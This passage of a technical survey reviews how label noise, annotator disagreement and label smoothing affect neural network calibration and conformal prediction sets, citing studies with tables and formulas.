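Forward correction can also fail even with the exact error rates. When Feng and colleagues supplied them, accuracy still peaked early and then fell to the level of uncorrected training. The correction changes what a perfect learner would predict, but a network that can memorise each example still gets its best training score by giving one class all the probability. Feng and colleagues then froze a pretrained network, trained only a linear classifier on its features, and added mixup. This raised the accuracy of forward correction from 63.3% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. But on clothing photographs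 with naturally noisy labels, the same method reached only 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training.

### A decision encoder trained on noisy labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how wrong training labels affect the confidence of Laya, a pretrained language network with about 395 million parameters. Laya reads a message and a question with a fixed set of options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each option a probability. A large language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and their labels. Khan and Misri replaced some of these labels with wrong ones and tested each resulting version of Laya on 1,065 examples whose labels they left unchanged.

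| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.9% | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% switched evenly | 86.7% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% switched evenly | 83.5% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% switched evenly | 78.1% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20% switched to a similar option | 79.4% | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

Label noise turned an overconfident model into an underconfident one. At 10% noise, the model was about as underconfident as it had been overconfident without noise. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it hardly changed. Accuracy hardly changed either, so a developer who looked only at these two metrics would have seen almost no sign of the shift.

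These results are close to what the formula predicts. Suppose the true probability of the model's answer averages 86.9%, the accuracy of the models trained on clean labels. For questions with three to twelve options, a perfect learner's average confidence would be 78–79% at 10% noise, 70–71% at 20% and 53–55% at 40%. The measured averages were 82.1%, 71.2% and 53.8%.

This agreement could come from the network learning the noisy probabilities, from temperature fitting after training, or from both. Laya's software fits temperatures on examples held back from the training file. In the noisy runs those examples had wrong labels too, so the fitting would push confidence towards the noisy frequencies. Khan and Misri say their experiment can't separate the two causes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that calibration methods are more sensitive to label noise than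 training is, so the effect of temperature fitting could be substantial.

In the last row of the table, each wrong label was the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. This noise reduced accuracy more than evenly spread noise at the same rate, but it gave a lower ECE. Average confidence was almost the same in both cases, at 72.2% and 71.2%, so the ECE was lower mainly because the additional wrong answers brought accuracy closer to confidence.

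Each result with noisy labels comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain, although all four models were underconfident. Training also lasted only four passes through the data, and Khan and Misri did not check whether the model had memorised any wrong labels. Longer training might well have changed the result. On 143 examples with unchanged labels, training for 54 passes instead of four raised the ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%.

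### Noise inside the network

A network trained on wrong labels can learn good internal features but still compute bad probabilities from them. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) compared the internal signals of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with clean or noisy labels. For each test image, they found the other image with the most similar signals in one network, then checked how similar the two images' signals were in the other network. If near neighbours in one network are also near neighbours in the other, the two networks contain much the same information about the images.

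In very large networks, moderate label noise mainly affected the logits and had almost no effect on the hidden layers. Even in a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, the loss of information appeared only in the last step before softmax. This suggests that retraining just the last layer on a small set of clean labels could repair much of the damage.

Training on completely random labels harmed a network's hidden layers on MNIST. A classifier built on their features was less accurate than one built on the features of an untrained network. However, *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that networks trained with data augmentation fitted random labels only in their last layers, and the earlier layers still learned useful features. Augmentation may help because the altered copies of an image all have the same label, which teaches the network to ignore the alterations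 even if the label is wrong.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing adds a controlled amount of noise on purpose. It takes a share α of each label's probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the recorded class gets a target of

$$1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target for the labelled class to 0.91. Giving one training example in ten a random label would have the same effect on a perfect learner. But smoothing changes every example in the same way, so there are no individual mistakes to memorise. A network that fits the smoothed targets exactly has 91% confidence on its training examples, whereas one that fits the randomly changed labels exactly has 100%.

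Label smoothing can improve the calibration of a network that would otherwise be overconfident. If the labels are already noisy and the network isn't memorising them, smoothing makes underconfidence worse. With ten classes, 20% label noise and smoothing of α = 0.1, a perfect learner would give the true class a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.80, even for inputs whose class is certain.

Smoothing wouldn't change a perfect learner's ranking of errors, but it weakens the ranking in real networks. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that differed only in α. They tested one on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes, and counted the errors among the most confident 10% of answers (about 9,100 answers).

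| α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Smoothing lowered the error rate across all the images but made the most confident answers much less reliable. Most of the extra errors among those confident answers were on sketches, which the network had not seen in training.

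Xia and colleagues explain this by comparing the training updates with and without smoothing. If the predicted class has a true probability of q, smoothing adds a downward push on its score of

$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Suppose a network gives two answers the same confidence, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other 50%. With 1,000 classes, label smoothing pushes down the score of the likelier answer almost twice as hard. Right answers therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones, so confidence becomes less reliable for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right.

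The size of the scores still contains some of the lost information. In networks trained with smoothing, wrong answers tend to have a higher top score than right answers with the same softmax confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend logit normalisation, which divides the scores for each input by a measure of their overall size and ranks answers by the largest result. This recovered much of the lost ranking quality in smoothed networks but made little difference in networks trained without smoothing. The result is not a probability, so a user who needs calibrated probabilities still has to convert it.

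Given these findings, the label smoothing that improved calibration under distribution shift in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues may also have made mistakes harder to find.

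## What does calibration mean when the test labels are wrong or disputed?

A calibration test compares stated probabilities with test labels, so its meaning depends on what the labels record. Some questions, such as whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, have one true answer that annotators sometimes get wrong. For these, the probabilities should match how often each answer is true, even when the labels are wrong. People disagree about other questions, such as how severe an insulting comment is, because there is no single answer. The natural target is then the share of people who would choose each answer.

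The same votes can justify different probabilities, depending on whether the question has one true answer. Suppose four of five annotators say yes. If there is one true answer, both answers were equally likely beforehand, and each annotator is independently right 80% of the time, the probability that the true answer is yes is about 98%. If there is no single answer, the best estimate of the share of people who would say yes is about 80%.

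### One true answer, recorded with errors

The perfect learner of noisy labels in the previous section was always right but had only 80% confidence, so it was underconfident by 20 percentage points. If 20% of the test labels are wrong too, it appears to be right 80% of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A second network that gives the same answers with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ECE is 20% when measured against the noisy labels. A developer who chose the network with the lower ECE on these labels would therefore choose the one that is less well calibrated.

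Adding test examples makes the measured ECE more precise but doesn't remove the bias caused by wrong labels. Averaging the labels of several annotators who are each wrong 20% of the time leaves the same bias. A majority vote can reduce it. If three such annotators make errors independently, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. The vote helps less if they tend to misread the same images, and not at all if they always make the same mistakes.

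Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct the labels instead. Their method covers yes/no questions. Let A be 1 if an annotator says yes and 0 if the annotator says no. Let a be the chance that the annotator says yes when the truth is no, and b the chance when the truth is yes. The corrected label is

$$U = \frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, a yes becomes about 1.29 and a no becomes about −0.14. Neither number makes sense as a label for a single example, but they average to the true label. The average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 when the truth is yes, and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 when it is no.

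Suppose a network gives a group of examples a 60% probability of yes, and 60% of them are truly yes. This annotator will say yes to only 52% of them, so the network seems to overstate the probability by 8 points. The average corrected label is (0.52 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.6, which shows that the network is calibrated. Hanada and Futami's noise-corrected ECE makes this comparison in every group:

$$\text{NC-ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{U}_m - \bar{p}_m\right|$$

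Here $\bar{U}_m$ is the average corrected label in group m and $\bar{p}_m$ is the average stated probability of yes.

Three kinds of error affect this estimate. One comes from grouping predictions, and it also affects the ordinary ECE. Suppose a network predicts 25% for half of its inputs and 75% for the other half, but every input has a 50% chance of being positive. Its true ECE is 25%, but a tester who puts all the predictions in one group will measure zero because the two errors cancel.

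Another problem is sampling error, which the correction amplifies. An annotator with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 is barely better than chance, and the corrected labels are 3 and −2 instead of 1 and 0. If half the true answers are yes, a tester needs 25 times as many of these labels as clean ones for the same precision. Even with good annotators, chance differences between the labels and the probabilities give a perfectly calibrated predictor a positive ECE. In a simulation with 8,000 examples and three annotators, Hanada and Futami's estimate for such a predictor was off by 1.3 points on average.

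The last source is error in the estimates of a and b. If the tester in the example above believed that b was 0.9, the average corrected label would be 0.525 instead of 0.6. More test examples would not reduce this error unless they also improved those estimates.

### How annotators reveal their own error rates

We can't work out a and b from one annotator's labels alone. An annotator who says yes 52% of the time might have the error rates above, or might make no errors on a set where 52% of the correct answers are yes. We observe one frequency but have three unknowns: a, b and the true share of yes answers.

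Three annotators are enough to estimate all the unknowns. Their answers can form eight patterns, which give seven independent frequencies for the seven unknowns (three a's, three b's and the true share). If the annotators make mistakes independently, they agree more often than chance only because they are responding to the same truth, so the amount of agreement between each pair indicates how accurate the annotators are.

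Two annotators are enough if the network's scores can separate the examples into two groups with different true shares of yes answers. The network doesn't need to be calibrated. In each group we can measure how often each annotator says yes and how often both do. That gives six frequencies for six unknowns, which are the true share in each group and two error rates for each annotator. In both cases we also have to assume that annotators say yes more often when the truth is yes, because otherwise the data would fit equally well with every true answer reversed.

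Hanada and Futami assume that annotators make mistakes independently, given the true answer and the network's score, and that annotators' error rates do not vary with that score. Both assumptions are strong, and both are doubtful for images. A blurred photograph could mislead all three annotators and also lower the network's confidence. Shared mistakes would tend to make the annotators look more accurate than they are, so the correction would be too small.

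### When human votes reverse the result

Hanada and Futami first tested recalibration on four tabular datasets, with simulated annotators and six kinds of predictor. They divided the predictions into ten ranges and replaced each probability with the average label in its range. This raised the mean ECE from 8.0% to 10.1% with ordinary averaged labels, but lowered it to 1.4% with corrected labels. Temperature scaling on corrected labels lowered it only to 6.3% and made calibration worse on one dataset. However, the ten-range method leaves at most ten distinct probabilities, and its mathematical guarantee covers only calibration, not how much information the predictions keep.

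Hanada and Futami then used real human mistakes from CIFAR-10N, for which three people relabelled each CIFAR-10 training photograph. They reduced the ten classes to animal or vehicle and took the probability of "animal" from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They used the original CIFAR-10 labels as the reference, not for recalibration.

| Version of the predictions | ECE against reference labels | ECE against human votes | Noise-corrected ECE |
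|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Recalibrated to human votes | 4.4% | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Recalibrated to corrected labels | 0.5% | 4.3% | 0.5% |

Recalibrating to the votes doubled the calibration error, although it seemed to remove most of it. The noise-corrected ECE was close to the reference value in every row, even though it used only human votes.

This result is encouraging because the assumptions probably don't hold exactly. In the study that introduced CIFAR-10N, people's mistakes depended on the image. But the result comes from one test of one network, on photographs that nearly all have a clear correct label. The method may do worse when people's mistakes are concentrated on images that are also hard for the network to classify.

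### Corrections that need only one label per example

Many datasets have only one label per example. The thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* presents a noise-robust ECE for this case, which also works with more than two classes. Suppose a fraction e of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The true accuracy in each group of predictions is then approximately

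$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - \frac{e}{K-1}}{1 - e - \frac{e}{K-1}}$$

This is the earlier formula for noisy probabilities, solved for the true probability. With two classes, it is equivalent to Hanada and Futami's correction with a = e and b = 1 − e. The method works without identifying which labels are wrong, because ECE depends only on the average accuracy in each group. A second version handles uneven noise using a table of how often annotators mislabel each class as each of the others.

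The thesis uses this measure to choose a temperature. The results below are for a 50-layer network trained on clean labels, with 20% of the recalibration labels wrong and the noise rate known. The ECE here uses equal-sized groups.

| Images | No recalibration | Temperature from noisy labels | Temperature from noise-robust ECE | Temperature from clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6% | 11.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
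| Skin lesions | 3.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Colon tissue | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |

Wrong labels make the network look less accurate than it is, so ordinary temperature scaling sets the temperature too high and leaves the network underconfident. The correction removes nearly all of this error, but only if the noise rate it uses is about right. When the rates had to be estimated from noisy training data, it failed on the full chest X-ray collection, where more than 60% of the images show no disease. With 5% of the labels wrong, its ECE was 12.8% with the estimated rates and 4.3% with the true rates, compared with 5.9% for ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels.

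Like Hanada and Futami's method, this one assumes that label errors are independent of the network's prediction given the true label. When each example has only one label, we can't estimate the noise from agreement between annotators, so we need another way to estimate it.

*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a model without estimating the noise rate. Its method, loss-weighted calibration (LWCal), computes the log score penalty for each recalibration label and gives less weight, as little as 0.05, to labels with unusually high penalties, which are those the model considers unlikely. It then uses weighted isotonic regression to fit a non-decreasing map from the old probabilities to new ones.

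LWCal relies on the model being mostly right when it disagrees with a label, because it cannot distinguish wrong labels from an overconfident model. Suppose a model gives ten examples a 90% probability of yes, and a label of yes gets a weight of 0.66 while a label of no gets 0.05. If all ten are truly yes and two labels are wrong, the weighted average is 98%, which is close to the truth. If the labels are all correct and only seven of the ten are yes, the weighted average is still 97%, so LWCal makes an overconfident model worse.

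Liu and colleagues tested LWCal on nine yes/no tabular tasks, adding wrong labels to both the training and the recalibration data. The models were random forests, not neural networks.

| Wrong labels | ECE of original probabilities | Ordinary isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 12.7% |
| 40% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 19.8% |

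Averaged over all noise levels, LWCal reduced the ECE from 18.8% to 11.3%, and isotonic regression on clean labels would have reached 5.7%. LWCal may have succeeded partly because wrong training labels pull probabilities towards 50%, so a method that pushes them away from 50% will often be correcting a real error. At 40% noise, too many labels are wrong and the model is too inaccurate for this to work.

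LWCal also did less well when annotators missed positive cases more often than they marked negative cases as positive. It then lowered the ECE from 18.5% to 14.6% but made the log score worse. Across all the noisy tests, the area under the ROC curve fell slightly, from 0.900 to 0.891, because the new map sometimes gives different inputs the same probability. Liu and colleagues offer a cautious version that moves back towards the original probabilities when the model's predictions contradict many labels. It had a slightly higher average ECE but a better log score.

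### When there is no single answer to be right about

All these corrections assume that a true answer exists. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often comes from real ambiguity in the concept rather than from error. Correcting the minority's labels would then remove information about the question.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) explains why the usual calibration test fails when people disagree about the correct label. Suppose that on each question, 70 of 100 people choose one answer and 30 choose another. A model that reproduces this split has a confidence of 70%. If the test counts the majority answer as correct, the model is right every time, so it appears underconfident by 30 points. It could reach an ECE of zero on these questions only by assigning 100% to the majority answer, which would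 hide the disagreement.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which annotators judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset includes only pairs on which five earlier votes had been close, and has 100 new votes for each. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, with an "oracle" that outputs the human vote shares. They measured the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

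| Predictions | ECE against the majority answer | Average distance from the human votes |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14% | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 3% | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 25% | 0 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but brought its predictions only slightly closer to the human votes. It led to fewer very large errors, but also fewer predictions that were almost exactly right.

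Baan and colleagues propose that a model's predicted probabilities should match the human vote shares on every input. A model that always predicts the base rate would fail this test, so the test covers informativeness as well as calibration.

Baan and colleagues' distance also requires many votes per question. They describe it as a proper scoring rule, but this is true only if the vote shares are known precisely. With one vote per question and a true split of 70 to 30, the expected distance is lowest for a model that assigns 100% to the majority answer. The expected Brier score is lowest at 70%, however few votes there are.

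### Calibrating to a randomly chosen person

A less demanding alternative is to keep ECE but score each answer against the label of a randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority label, as Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) do in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. A confidence of 70% then means about 70% of people would agree with the answer, and the oracle has an ECE of zero.

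Like ordinary calibration, calibration against people's votes doesn't require a model to be informative. If 90% of people agree with each of a model's answers to half the questions and 60% agree with each of its answers to the other half, the model can get an ECE of zero by stating 75% confidence every time. Its confidence would still differ from the share of people who agree by an average of 0.15.

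Tao and colleagues used artificial data to show that recalibrating on majority labels can worsen calibration against individual annotators' labels. They generated three clusters of points, two with an undisputed class and one where 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another. They trained and recalibrated a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling gave a temperature of 0.62, which sharpened the predictions. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% against the labels of randomly chosen annotators.

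When annotators disagree, fitting the temperature to their majority label makes it too low, whereas random label errors make it too high. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10H, the best temperature was 2.03 for majority labels and 3.18 for the full distribution of human labels.

If the original annotations still exist, recalibrating with one randomly chosen annotation per example can be enough. On all four of Tao and colleagues' benchmarks, this worked as well as using the full distribution of annotations. If 30% of people choose the minority answer, about 30% of the sampled annotations will record it, so the best log score comes from giving the majority answer a probability of 70%. Taking the majority vote before recalibrating discards this information. But if the minority votes are mistakes, recalibrating with single annotations produces the bias that Hanada and Futami set out to remove.

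An engineer therefore has to decide what the disagreement means before choosing a method, and may not be able to tell from the votes alone. Two of Tao and colleagues' benchmarks pair images of skin lesions with simulated disagreement among dermatologists. A model calibrated to those opinions predicts what a dermatologist would say, which may differ from the probability that the lesion is cancerous. A biopsy can usually show whether it is.

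### How large the gap is in practice

Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured how much recalibration loses by using majority labels. The study covered nine configurations, consisting of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and three language networks on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. For each one, Dogah fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to human vote shares, then compared the two on unused examples. The measure was the Brier score against the vote shares, summed over the classes:

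$$\text{gap} = \text{Brier}(\text{temperature from majority labels}) - \text{Brier}(\text{temperature from vote shares})$$

The gap was positive in all nine configurations. It averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language, where people disagree more. The temperature fitted to vote shares was always higher, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Isotonic regression gave similar gaps, so temperature scaling's single parameter doesn't explain them.

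A positive gap is to be expected, because Dogah fitted the second temperature to the same score and the same kind of data as the final test, so the gap's size is more informative. For images, it is tiny compared with Brier scores of around 0.14, so majority labels did little harm. For language, it is large, but disagreement may not be the only cause. In five of the six language configurations, the temperature fitted to vote shares also lowered the ECE against *majority* labels, in one case from 24.1% to 4.1%. The ordinary temperature had therefore left these networks overconfident even when judged against majority labels. One likely reason is that ChaosNLI contains unusually difficult pairs, which would make this partly a case of distribution shift.

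Dogah also found that larger models had larger gaps on images and on one part of ChaosNLI, but smaller gaps on the other part. Dogah treats that last result as inconclusive because accuracy there was only 50–53%. The paper calls this near chance, although guessing evenly among three answers would give 33%. The largest network had about 340 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, and the language networks were fine-tuned for only one pass over 10,000 examples. The annotators were all English speakers, so the vote shares might differ with other annotators.

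### Which questions divide people

A model's probabilities can match human votes well on average without being informative about individual questions. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied severity ratings of cyberbullying comments, with five labels per comment. Adjusting a model's output probabilities with a 12-parameter map brought their average distance from the human labels to 0.233. Adding training on the label distributions lowered that distance only to 0.228.

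Much of the remaining distance may be due to chance. If people in general split 60 to 40 on a yes/no question, even a model that predicts that split exactly will differ from the shares among five voters by 0.17 on average. With 100 voters per question, the average distance drops to about 0.04.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) distinguishes how closely predictions match human label distributions on average from how well they rank questions by human uncertainty. A few annotators per question are enough for the average match, and smoothing every prediction by the same rule recovered it. No amount of smoothing recovered the ranking, which required many annotators to learn. Small panels are poor guides to the ranking because questions with very different levels of disagreement can produce the same votes. Five people will split four to one in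 favour of yes on 41% of the questions where 80% of all people would say yes, but also on 26% of those where only 60% would.

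## Can prediction sets keep their coverage and stay small enough to use?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. The set contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%, which is called its coverage. The method achieves this coverage even if the network's own probabilities are badly wrong, provided that new cases resemble the examples used to calibrate the method. Keeping the set small is harder, because a set can have good coverage simply by including nearly every possible answer.

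### From scores to sets

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, starts with a trained network and some labelled examples held out from training. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration examples and we want 90% coverage.

1. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the network considers its label unlikely. A simple choice is 1 minus the label's probability.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
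3. For a new input, score every possible answer and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.85, the set contains every class that has a probability of at least 0.15. In general, for n examples and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the guarantee for a new input X with true answer Y and set C(X):

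$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Coverage is 90% because the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. This requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, as it is for independent draws from one population. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The model does not have to be correct. A network that outputs random numbers also gets 90% coverage, but its sets contain about 90% of the classes.

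The coverage guarantee holds on average over new inputs and possible calibration sets. For one particular calibration set, coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points if the set has 99 examples, and by about 1 point if it has 1,000.

### Good coverage without information

In a ten-class problem, a method can reach 90% coverage without giving the user any information about any input, by returning all ten classes on a random 90% of inputs and an empty set on the rest. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious failure. If a model has memorised 90% of the population and is useless on everyone else, its prediction sets can reach 90% coverage while always missing the true label for the people it has not seen.

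Even an accurate network can produce prediction sets that are empty and therefore useless. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* reports a CIFAR-10 test in which the sets had 90.0% coverage and an average size of 0.9, so at least one set in ten was empty. The network was presumably right more than 90% of the time, so the method had to leave some sets empty to bring coverage down to the target.

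Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, if the inputs are continuous, a method that guarantees 90% coverage on every individual input for every possible distribution must return intervals of infinite expected length. Practical methods therefore aim for good coverage within groups of inputs. For regression, *Robust and Scalable Uncertainty Estimation with Conformal Prediction for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Hu, Musielewicz and colleagues, 2022) compares interval widths only between calibrated methods at the same confidence level.

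### Calibrating on wrong labels

Suppose there are ten classes, the network always identifies the true class, and 20% of the calibration labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. The true class then matches 80% of the recorded labels, and each other class matches about 2.2%. The true class plus four others covers 88.9%, and a fifth other class raises this to 91.1%, so the sets need about 5.5 classes on average to reach 90%. These sets are valid because they always contain the true class, but a set with only that class would have been enough.

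Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, prove that sets calibrated on noisy labels still cover the true ones under several conditions. In one case, a random class replaces a share e of the labels. It may happen to be the right class, so with ten classes and e = 0.2 only 18% of the labels are wrong. Coverage of the recorded labels is then

$$\text{noisy coverage} = (1-e)\times\text{true coverage} + e\times\frac{\text{average set size}}{K}$$

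The last fraction is the chance that a set contains a randomly drawn class. If the network ranks the classes correctly and each set consists of the top-ranked classes, a set contains the true label at least as often as it contains a random class. Coverage of the true labels is therefore at least as high as coverage of the noisy labels. Einbinder and colleagues prove similar results for regression, for example when the noise is symmetric.

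Einbinder and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10H, calibrating on one annotator's labels and testing against the majority vote of about 50. The two differed on about 5% of images. Coverage rose from 90% to about 93%, and the sets became larger. They conclude that correcting for noise is unnecessary except in pathological cases.

Some of the exceptions are quite plausible. In their simulations, coverage fell below 90% when the noise relabelled rare classes as the most common one, as might happen if annotators miss abnormal scans. In regression, it also fell when noise pulled the recorded values towards their mean, which made the intervals too narrow. They prove that for any kind of noise, some score gives lower coverage with noisy labels than with clean ones.

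Their conclusion is also about coverage, and set size can be a serious problem even when coverage is safe. With 5% noise, the true class alone matches 95% of the recorded labels, so a perfect classifier needs no extra classes to reach 90%. With e = 0.2, the formula says that a perfect classifier needs half of all the classes, however many there are. The thesis measured almost exactly that with real networks:

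| Dataset | Clean labels | Noisy labels, e = 0.2 | Noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1.1 classes, 90.0% | 5.1 classes, 99.9% | 1.3 classes, 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 6.5 classes, 90.0% | 50.5 classes, 99.8% | 9.0 classes, 93.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 16.6 classes, 90.0% | 502.6 classes, 99.9% | 20.9 classes, 91.9% |

Each cell gives the average set size and the coverage of true labels. The corrected method solves the formula for true coverage and looks for the threshold where it reaches 90%. It then adds a safety margin for sampling error, so its coverage is above the target. With 25,000 ImageNet calibration images, the margin was 1.9 percentage points.

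*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023), an earlier proposal, also aimed to shrink these sets, but the margin it adds to the coverage target grows with the number of classes. In the thesis's ImageNet test, the margin was 46.6 percentage points. This raised the target from 90% to 136.6%, which is impossible to meet, so the method returned all 1,000 classes.

The thesis's correction requires the noise rate e. The engineer knows e if the noise was added deliberately to protect privacy, but otherwise has to estimate it, and an overestimate makes the sets too small. Suppose one-class sets cover 80% of the true labels on a ten-class task and e is 0.1. An engineer who estimates e as 0.2 will calculate coverage of about 89%.

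For uneven noise, the method needs the rate at which annotators mislabel each class as each other class. On CIFAR-100 with errors only between neighbouring classes, it reached 90.0% coverage with an average of 6.5 classes per set, compared with 48.9 without correction. This result has no formal guarantee because this version omits the safety margin, which is too large to be useful for uneven noise. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) removes the coverage error when the threshold is updated as new labels arrive, but only for evenly spread noise at a known rate.

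Real human mistakes did much less damage than simulated ones. People probably confuse similar-looking classes, which the network also ranks near the top, so the sets need few extra classes to include the wrong labels. The thesis used CIFAR-10N, where about 18% of the individual annotators' labels were wrong. With the first annotator's labels, the uncorrected sets had 2.0 classes and 93.2% coverage. Correcting as if the errors were evenly spread reduced the sets to 1.8 classes and coverage to 91.4%. With majority-vote labels, however, the same correction lowered coverage from 91.7% to 88.5%, below the target.

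### Reweighting after a shift

Distribution shift also breaks exchangeability, but it often makes the threshold too low rather than too high. Suppose a network's prediction sets cover 95% of clear images and 45% of foggy ones. Coverage is 90% when one image in ten is foggy and falls to 70% when half are.

Tibshirani and colleagues correct this by weighting the calibration scores. Each example's weight is the likelihood ratio

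$$w(x) = \frac{\text{probability of input } x \text{ in the new data}}{\text{probability of input } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

In the fog example, each foggy image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56, so that the two groups have equal total weight. The threshold then rises until the sets cover 90% of the new mix. The guarantee still applies only to average coverage, so foggy images may have lower coverage than clear ones.

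Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative than its size suggests. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

For 1,000 images, 100 of them foggy, this gives 360.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression and 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% but made the intervals longer. Coverage also varied more from split to split, entirely because weighting reduced the effective sample size.

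The true ratio is rarely known, but an engineer can estimate it from unlabelled new inputs by training a classifier to tell them from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input x probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out. In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage with either logistic regression or random forests. The random forests sometimes made the intervals much longer, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to limit the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, because a probability of exactly 1 gives an infinite weight.

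That problem is likely to be worse for images, since a classifier can often tell a new camera's pictures from the old ones with near certainty. For an unfamiliar input, the method assigns the input's own share of the total weight to an infinitely high score. If that share is more than 10%, the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every answer. With calibration weights that sum to 1,000, this happens to any input with a weight above about 111. The resulting set is valid and reflects the lack of relevant data, but it doesn't help anyone choose an answer.

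*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calls this weighting the standard tool for covariate shift and examines what it guarantees for a particular calibration set. In one example, the ratio is about 21 in a small region and 0.99 elsewhere. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio reduce the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 21, although the rule of thumb above reduces it by only about 17%. A cautious guarantee can therefore make prediction sets much wider than the shift requires.

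Reweighting also assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed. If a new strain of a disease looks different on X-rays, reweighting the old examples will not reveal the change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar method for label shift, where the classes become more or less common but each looks the same as before. The method needs the ratio of each class's new frequency to its old one.

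### Auditing the network on new data

Zhou and colleagues' method, audited conformal prediction, needs some labelled examples from the new population but no knowledge of how the data changed. The method uses half of these examples to train an "audit" model, which predicts whether the old network's top answer is right from signals such as the network's confidence and the input's distance from familiar examples. It then gives the top answer this predicted probability and divides the rest among the other classes, according to which ones were correct when the network made similar mistakes. The remaining labelled examples are used to calibrate the sets in the usual way, so average coverage is guaranteed even if the audit model is poor.

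They tested this on CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which had severely altered contrast, with 2,000 labelled examples. To see where coverage failed, they grouped the test images by how often the old network was right on similar images. It was right about 18% of the time in the lowest group and 92% in the highest.

| Method | All images | Least reliable group | Most reliable group |
|---|---|---|---|
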